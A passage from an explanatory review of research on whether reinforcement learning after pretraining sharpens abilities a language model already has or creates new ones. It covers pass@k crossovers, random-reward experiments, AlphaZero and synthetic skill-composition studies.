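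By contrast, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every k. Distillation can bring in solutions from outside, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a solution only after the model has produced it.

### Gains from random rewards

Some support for sharpening comes from training with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in grading, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which a program rewarded answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the program rewarded correct answers. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when the program rewarded only the format of an answer, or rewarded wrong answers. Random rewards can't teach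 a model mathematics, so it must have had the ability already.

However, the gains were largely confined to Qwen. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. One explanation is that Qwen's training data contained the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random rewards make such a model retrieve memorised answers instead of working them out. If so, the experiment shows that training can bring out memorised answers, but not that it can bring out a general ability to reason.

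Shao and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm itself causes the effect. Random rewards push each kind of answer up as often as down, so on average they should change nothing. But GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability (clipping), and they conjectured that this limit favours what the model already does often. Qwen often reasons by writing program code, which helps it in mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it attributes the effect to the model's strength instead. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so few of them are rewarded by chance.

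Mao and colleagues tested these explanations on checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, using newly generated arithmetic problems that no training text could have contained. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, training each 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one improved by an average of 2.9 points, from 2.5%, and the later one by 13.7 points, from 13.5%. The same number of wrong answers were rewarded by chance in both cases, so the difference in improvement must come from the model being trained.

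Mao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to many checkpoints and found three phases. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones did not. From mid-training on, random rewards could also produce large gains. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so models with the same low score can differ greatly in how much they are ready to learn. One run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% even though its training prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the question with random tokens. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

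The largest of these figures are less impressive than they seem because they come from the best of many runs. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, one run raised the later checkpoint to 80%, but the average gain over the 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Researchers can find the best run only by checking answers, which brings back the information that the random rewards left out. Comparing average gains avoids this problem, and the comparison suggests that mid-training prepares a model to benefit from almost any further training.

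### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on answers a model already favours, a program should be able to do the same without changing any weights. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tried this with a program that draws whole answers approximately in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and decides at random, with odds that depend on the probabilities, whether to keep the new version.

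On tests of mathematics, programming and science, base models sampled in this way came close to models trained with GRPO and sometimes beat them, while losing less variety in their answers. The method uses no checker and no training problems, so these results are good evidence that much of what GRPO achieves on such tests was already available in the base model. However, the method generates many more tokens for each answer than a trained model does.

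### Evidence of new solutions

ProRL (2025) argued that the training runs in such comparisons were too short, and that longer training on many kinds of problem does extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Agents that use tools may also have more to learn than models that answer in one step. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by searching a large collection of documents, often over dozens of steps. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, had already been through post-training and could work as an agent. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its average score for writing reports on biomedical questions rose from 66 to 85. The best of two reports by the trained agent scored higher than the best of sixteen by the starting model. The trained agent stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, whereas its lead should have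 shrunk with more attempts if training had only made existing successes more frequent.

Part of the improvement came from better summarising, a skill that mathematics problems rarely exercise. The agent had to summarise the record of its search whenever it grew too long. *KARL* tested the effect of these summaries in a related version of the agent, trained to find a single person or thing that fits many clues, by having one model search while another wrote the summaries. When the model from before training did the searching, its accuracy was 44% with its own summaries and 54% with the trained model's.

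Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a question, though. Of the clue questions that the starting model failed 16 times, the trained version solved 37.2% at least once in 16 attempts. But even if the model does not change, a question with a 2% success rate has a 72% chance of producing 16 failures, and a 28% chance of at least one success in the next 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues found most of their crossovers at more than 16 attempts. The KARL results therefore show a large gain at practical numbers of attempts, but they don't show what the starting model could have done in hundreds.

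Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256, the chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem may make the first attempt more likely to succeed, but it cannot raise pass@256, and it keeps narrowing the model's range of answers. Most updates in ordinary training are of this kind.

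To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems for which all eight of the model's current attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. GRPO would get no signal from problems with eight failures, because it subtracts the group's average reward. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, which made those answers less probable and moved probability to others the model had not tried. The model could already solve some of these problems if given enough attempts. By their calculation, a problem that the model would solve within 256 attempts 99% of the time still has an 87% chance of failing the first eight.

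They also followed 976 test problems through ordinary training. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of these at least once. By the twentieth pass, only 38 remained solved, and the model no longer solved 152 problems that the base model could.

The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. If an unchanged model gets one success in two batches of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch, so a single new success is weak evidence of a gain. If it gets five, all five would fall in the second batch about 3% of the time. At the end of training, 3 of the 38 gains met that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The paper's improved method, which gives most weight to problems with no success and ignores those solved at least half the time, kept pass@256 at or above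 the base model's level on all four benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, was three problems out of thirty in a single training run.

### When is a crossover real?

Most of this debate relied on pass@k curves that cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether chance could explain the crossings. Yang counted a crossing as real only if there was clear evidence both that the trained model leads at some small k and that it trails at some larger k. The test used the same problems for both models and corrected for testing many values of k at once.

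Of nine published models, only one met this standard at the usual limits on answer length, and only narrowly. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. The curves for all four crossed, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance, though they could also be real. In one of the other comparisons, which used 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, Yang estimated only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss of the size the data suggested.

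A tight limit on answer length can hide a loss of ability after training, because base models tend to write longer answers and the checker marks unfinished answers as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. On the same problems, there was no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000, and a clear one at 32,000.

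For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. The two smaller trained models share one base model and the two larger ones share another, and both base models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The numbers are differences in percentage points between the trained model and its base:

| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts | Clear crossover? |
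|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion weights | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL still showed a crossover in competition mathematics despite prolonged training, though this test doesn't cover the other subjects on which its developers based their claim. The results for the two larger models show that a crossover is not inevitable. Where crossovers do occur, the loss is small. DeepScaleR's two-point loss comes from 33 problems that only the base model solved, against 12 that only the trained model solved.

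### What causes the losses

Yang found that training can affect equally difficult problems differently, so it does not simply make easy problems easier and hard ones harder. The 1.5-billion-weight base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model succeeded in 105 attempts on one problem and in none on the other.

Sharpening can produce such a split if the wrong answers are distributed differently across problems. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 11% of the time. On the first, its mistakes are spread evenly over 89 different answers. On the second, a single wrong answer takes up 60% of attempts and the remaining mistakes are spread over 29 others. A simple form of sharpening is to square every probability and rescale. This raises the correct answer to 58% on the first problem and reduces it to 3% on the second. Rewards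 for correct answers work against this reduction, but only on problems where the model produces a correct answer during training.

The answers to the lost problems fit this explanation. On the 32,000-token test, the trained models gave the same wrong answer to a lost problem in more than half of their attempts, and in about half the cases that answer was also the base model's most common mistake. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

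The training method also affected the variety of answers. Yang trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO and a fifth by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, then tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts at each. In a separate test, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem, the fine-tuned model 8.6, and the GRPO models just over 4. The main GRPO version's score with one attempt rose by 23 points, about twice the fine-tuned model's gain. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the fine-tuned model stayed ahead of it at every number of attempts. At 4,096 attempts, the GRPO versions solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. These were short runs on a small model, but they support Yue and colleagues'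 distinction between learning from one's own attempts and learning from outside solutions.

Zhou emphasises missing training signals more. A problem that the model solves one time in a hundred usually provides no training signal for GRPO, while updates for other problems keep changing the same weights, so the rare solution can disappear before training rewards it. Zhou therefore tested the base model on each problem eight times. If no attempt succeeded, training kept the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of applying GRPO. In three runs on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, this method outperformed ordinary GRPO both on the first attempt and with many attempts. Some of this loss is therefore avoidable, although Zhou does not claim that the method finds solutions the base model lacked.

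Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that under certain conditions some loss is unavoidable. In this model of training, an answer comes from one of several strategies that all problems share. Strategy j has probability w_j and solves problem x with probability q_xj, so the success rate on problem x is

p_x = Σ w_j · q_xj

Training multiplies each w_j, the probability that the model uses strategy j, by a factor that grows exponentially with the strategy's average success, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 80% of problems can be solved only with strategy A and 20% only with strategy B, and the model uses each strategy half the time. It solves 50% of problems on the first attempt. If training raises the use of A to 90%, the overall score rises to 74%, but success on the problems that need B falls from 50% to 10%. When both models get three or more attempts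 at each problem, the original model solves more of them.

The theorem states that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any update that raises the average success rate must lower the rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, a crossover follows. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the success rate need not fall on any of them. Liu concludes that reinforcement cannot widen the range of problems a model solves. But the theorem's model of training has a fixed list of strategies whose success rates never change, so it assumes that training cannot create or improve one. The theorem explains why reweighting strategies can lower success on some problems, but it can't show whether training also does something else.

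### Lucky guesses and tiny probabilities

At large k, a model can be right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they excluded one ambiguous case for the base model. The samples are small, but guessing explains little of these results. Crossovers in programming are also hard to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

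Wen and colleagues suggested counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They argue that, by this standard, reinforcement learning does improve the model's reasoning. Their measure addresses a weakness of pass@k, but it needs a reliable judge of reasoning, which is harder to build than a program that compares two numbers.

No number of failed attempts can prove that an ability is absent. Yang compares a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts with one that it solves once in a hundred thousand. Both will probably show no success in 256 attempts, but within 4,096 attempts the model has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. The claim that training adds no ability that the base model lacks can therefore be tested only up to a stated number of attempts. The same limit applies to problems that the trained model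 seems to have lost the ability to solve, because it may still solve some of them very rarely.

Whether one success in 256 attempts counts as an ability depends on whether the user has a way to identify the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all 256 programs and keep the one that passes, so the base model's rare successes are useful, and losing them makes the model less useful to that programmer. A patient who asks a medical question has no such test and couldn't tell the right answer from the 255 wrong ones. The model becomes useful to that patient when its success rate rises from one in 256 to nine in ten.

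Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. With a 30% success rate at each step, a model completes the task about once in 29 billion attempts. At 90%, it succeeds about one time in eight. Training that made each step more reliable, without adding any new kind of step, would therefore make a practically impossible task feasible.

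## When can further training create an ability the base model lacked?

Reinforcement learning can produce a capability without any pretraining. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started it from random weights and gave it only the rules. In chess, it overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. AlphaZero trained on no human games, but during training it discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings.

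### Why self-play worked

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, a search program explores possible continuations, guided by the network, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts give a second set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then lowers

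loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term improves the network's prediction of the game's result. The second brings its move probabilities closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so much of its final strength was in the weights.

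This loop depended on unusual conditions. The rules of chess are a perfect simulator, so 5,000 specialised chips could generate games without human involvement. Every game produced a result, and even a beginner won sometimes because its opponent was always equally strong. The domain was also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

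Most language tasks lack at least one of these conditions. Programs and formal proofs have automatic checkers, but no simulator can determine whether legal advice was good. Rewards are also far rarer for an untrained model. With random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts, and GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. Pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible by producing a model that sometimes succeeds.

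AlphaZero therefore refutes the general claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out existing abilities. It doesn't settle whether the shorter training of a pretrained language model also creates new ones. To test this, researchers have designed experiments in which they know what the model has and has not learned.

### Combining functions learned separately

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters, and func_15 puts each letter in angled quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b».

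In the first stage, they showed the definitions to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and collected its correct worked answers for single functions. They then removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on those answers, so it had to store the functions in its weights. In the second stage, they split the functions into two groups. They used GRPO to train the model on pairs from one group, rewarding only the correct final string, and tested it on chains from the other.

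Training on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. A model that received the same reinforcement learning on single functions reached about 90% on those, but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. If chaining functions were no harder than applying them one at a time, 90% accuracy on each would give about 0.9³, or 73%, on chains of three. Chaining was therefore a separate skill, which the model trained on single functions either lacked or did not use.

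The training method also mattered. Yuan and colleagues trained another model on the pairs by rejection fine-tuning, which collects a model's own correct answers and fine-tunes it to imitate them. This model solved only 15% of new pairs and at most 2.6% of chains of three, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 64% and 27%. In another language model's classification of the errors, more than half of the rejection-fine-tuned model's answers to three-function problems ignored the chain altogether. After reinforcement learning on pairs, that error disappeared, and most remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

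On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over the model it started from grew from 4 points when each had one attempt to about 25 when each had 1,024. On chains of one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it often does on public mathematics benchmarks.

Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle. Training on string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned Countdown's basic operations. A model that hadn't learned them failed completely. *Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar benefit from joining pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. Training on such pairs raised an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 46% to 74%.

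The main weakness of the string experiment is the starting model. Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included a great deal of program code with nested functions, and the first stage of the experiment then trained the model only on single calls. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to chain functions, or it may have led the model to apply a skill it already had to unfamiliar names.

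### A model with a known history

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer from scratch only on rewriting steps. Each rule replaces a letter with a string, or the string with the letter. If ae can become c, and bc can become a, then bae shrinks to bc and then to a.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the letter it came from. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The model had to learn to merge steps, such as going directly from bae to a, which never appeared in the pretraining data.

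The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. Merged steps started becoming more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500 rounds. By the end, most merged steps had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model was reusing a set of methods.

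Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to its neglect of failed attempts. Suppose n attempts at a problem succeed and m fail, and a certain kind of step occurs in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Leaving out some technical details, GRPO changes the frequency of that step in proportion to

k₊/n − k₋/m

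Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one of four correct answers and three of four wrong ones. GRPO makes the shortcut rarer, because its rate in correct answers minus its rate in wrong ones is 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the correct answers, so it teaches the model to copy the shortcut from the one that contains it.

What the model could discover through reinforcement learning also depended on its pretraining data. Merged steps became common only if that data contained many shortening steps in a row. Reinforcement learning did not achieve the same result when the data contained about as many shortening steps but fewer in a row. The model needed training on a procedure as well as on the separate rules.

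Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on simplifying logical circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved the over-length problems even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which no training problem had required, and did so correctly in seven of nine circuits.

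In both experiments, the original models could not solve the harder problems within the limit on answer length. With a higher limit, they might have solved some of them one step at a time. Training created a shorter method, which is a real ability under that limit but a more modest one than solving problems the original models could not have solved at any answer length.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining data

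Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied how difficult the training problems should be. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution only if every step was correct, which excluded lucky guesses.

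On problems of the same length as those in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much easier or harder. Zhang and colleagues call the range in between the model's "edge of competence". They suggest that studies of ordinary mathematics benchmarks found no new ability because pretraining had already covered those problems well.

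They also tested whether the skill carried over to a different setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning failed when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. That 1% was still a lot of text, 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens.

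For a fixed amount of computation, the best balance between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. Mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, followed by a little reinforcement learning, gave the best first attempts at problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, a shorter period of mid-training worked better, with most of the computation used for reinforcement learning. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems.

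### Habits that help a model improve

Two models with similar initial scores can improve by very different amounts from the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.2 model, each with 3 billion weights, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored poorly at first, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

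Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested the habits' effect by fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning as Qwen, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

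Continued pretraining could also produce the habits. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that displayed them and had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers. After Llama was trained on 8.3 million tokens of this text, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as it improved Qwen. Pages without the habits, rewritten in the same way, had little effect. These experiments are good evidence that the habits cause later improvement, at least in a puzzle where trying combinations and checking them is the natural method. Other tasks may depend on other habits.

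### Reinforcement learning before pretraining is finished

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning can improve it. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's first-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone worked about as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, although the model saw no worked solutions during the reinforcement learning.

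Some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them. The corpus was also unusually suitable because 20% of it was high-quality mathematics. That may be why reinforcement learning worked so early here, whereas Mao and colleagues found that even correct rewards hardly helped early checkpoints of OLMo 2.

On the harder competition problems in the MATH collection, reinforcement learning did less well relative to supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. Pretraining a model four times as large raised scores but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made that gain much larger.

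Bansal and colleagues also found that the order of training affects whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. When applied after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already brought in most of the available solutions, so reinforcement learning could only refine them. However, many crossovers, where the base model overtakes the trained one, appear only with more than 32 attempts.

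### When a model has the parts but never the whole

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the state of the base model and proposes two measurements to make before training. "Full-solution support" is the chance that the model solves the whole problem within the largest affordable number of attempts. "Primitive coverage" measures whether it can carry out each required operation when someone tells it which one to perform. If q₁, q₂ and so on are its success rates on the separate operations, then

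coverage = the smallest of q₁, q₂, …

A model that succeeds at three operations 99%, 95% and 20% of the time therefore has a coverage of 20%.

Qu uses these measurements to distinguish three situations. If both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model already does. If the model can perform the operations but rarely completes a solution, it has trouble combining them, and examples of complete solutions or rewards for intermediate steps may help. If both are low, the model has to learn the missing skills first.

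To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so F turns 48213 into 82134 and G turns it into 78213. Each problem combined both operations in a sequence of two to four steps. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same GRPO training. The table shows the share of new problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after GRPO:

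| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

All three models performed F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, but two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning because they never completed a combination. Gemma, the third model, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

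The results are much stronger evidence for full-solution support as a predictor than for primitive coverage. Models that had seen G only inside combinations failed at G on its own, so their primitive coverage was almost zero, yet they improved. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that adding primitive coverage improves a prediction based on full-solution support.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning depended on early success. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. This is consistent with the string experiment of Yuan and colleagues, whose model already solved some pairs before reinforcement learning and so had successes to learn from.

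### How far can rewards move a model?

Li and Liu explain the limit with the same description of reinforcement learning that Mitchell and colleagues used. If p₀(y) is the base model's probability for an answer y, R(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result of training is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, so an answer with a probability of one in a million could overtake a wrong answer with a probability of one half. But the model has to produce the correct answer before training can reward it, and in practice this requirement usually limits training long before the formula does. At eight attempts per visit, training would have to return to the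 problem about 125,000 times to expect one success.

For this reason, Li and Liu base their distinction between elicitation and creation on the model's "accessible support", the behaviour it can produce within a practical budget. The budget also limits how far training may move the model. They count it as elicitation when training stabilises behaviour that is already common, or amplifies behaviour that is rare but appears in repeated sampling, even when the score rises dramatically. Other behaviour lies behind a "barrier", a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. To cross it, a training method has to change how it generates attempts, for instance by keeping promising partial solutions, rewarding useful steps, or letting the model use tools. They reserve "creation" for changes of this kind and for training that brings in new information.

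AlphaZero fits this account well, because its search regularly found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Standard GRPO has no such search and can reward only complete answers the model wrote itself. However, the boundary between rare behaviour and behaviour behind a barrier is less clear. Li and Liu offer "accessible support" as a diagnostic idea, but there is no single agreed way to measure it.

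In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give an example of a method that reinforcement learning did not find. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to solve arithmetic problems in a disguised number system. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. One version of the model learned only forward solutions, another only backward ones, and a third learned both but chose between them at random.

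All three versions scored about 80% after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the version that could use both methods scored at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Neither learned the other method, although its individual steps were ordinary arithmetic. The reinforcement learning runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and included a penalty for diverging from the starting model, so longer training or a weaker penalty might have given a different result.

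### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, the student does not have to search for solutions, because a stronger model has already produced them. The training objective is the same whether the data are a thousand polite replies or a thousand proofs the student could not have found, but only the proofs contain methods new to the student.

This fits the result of Yue and colleagues, whose distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues found that the number of solutions in the training data also matters. With one written solution per problem, supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning on the first attempt and about as well with 8 or 32 attempts. With about 23 solutions per problem, it did better than reinforcement learning when both had 8 or 32 attempts. Collecting that many solutions usually requires expensive human work or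 a stronger model.

Both kinds of fine-tuning by imitation also lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues reduced this decline by averaging a supervised update and a reinforcement update at each step. The resulting model kept its general abilities and had the best pass@32 among the methods that used one solution per problem, though its first attempts were less accurate.

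Distilled material can be useful even when it is incorrect. Training on Claude's wrong solutions to Countdown problems was enough to teach Llama a productive approach to solving them.

Distillation is the clearest way for fine-tuning to add an ability to a language model. Olmo 3 Think, for instance, was fine-tuned on answers from other developers' models, and so inherited the results of their pretraining and reinforcement learning. But distillation can't explain how an ability first arises, because the first model to have it had no teacher to learn it from.

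### What counts as new?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that systematically combines existing abilities and solves problems the model could not solve before. This definition falls between two extremes. Every answer a language model writes is a sequence of tokens it could already produce, just as every chess game is a sequence of legal moves. If combinations of old elements never counted as new, AlphaZero would have learned nothing new about chess. But if every combination counted, a model would create an ability whenever it added two numbers it had not added before.

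Other researchers distinguish combining learned skills from doing something qualitatively new. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills and found that they rarely solved problems that needed both together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a different strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write simulation programs and reports 60% to 70% success on unseen combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, but near zero on qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. The paper suggests that combining skills was easier here than in mathematics because a programmer can merge two simulation modules, whereas a mathematical problem may need an additional idea to connect its parts.

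Learning to combine familiar steps into a longer chain may take more than repetition, because the structure of the combination matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each solution to a Countdown puzzle as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles that had more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose solutions had new tree shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Among trees of the same depth, those that leaned to the right remained difficult.

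Whether a solution counts as a new combination or a new strategy still depends on what counts as a part. A periodic path looks like a new kind of problem if the parts are whole simulation modules, but like a new combination if they are equations and lines of code. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* describes the gains of reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems entirely as new combinations of reusable steps. If the steps are small enough, someone could describe almost any success that way afterwards.

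Such a description is informative only if researchers write down the parts before training and predict what the model will learn from them. Qu's protocol requires this, and the predictions can fail. Two of Qu's three models knew both operations but never learned to combine them, and the forward-only model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues never began to work backwards. A model can therefore know all the parts of an ability and still lack the ability.

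## How do leading developers divide effort between pretraining and post-training?

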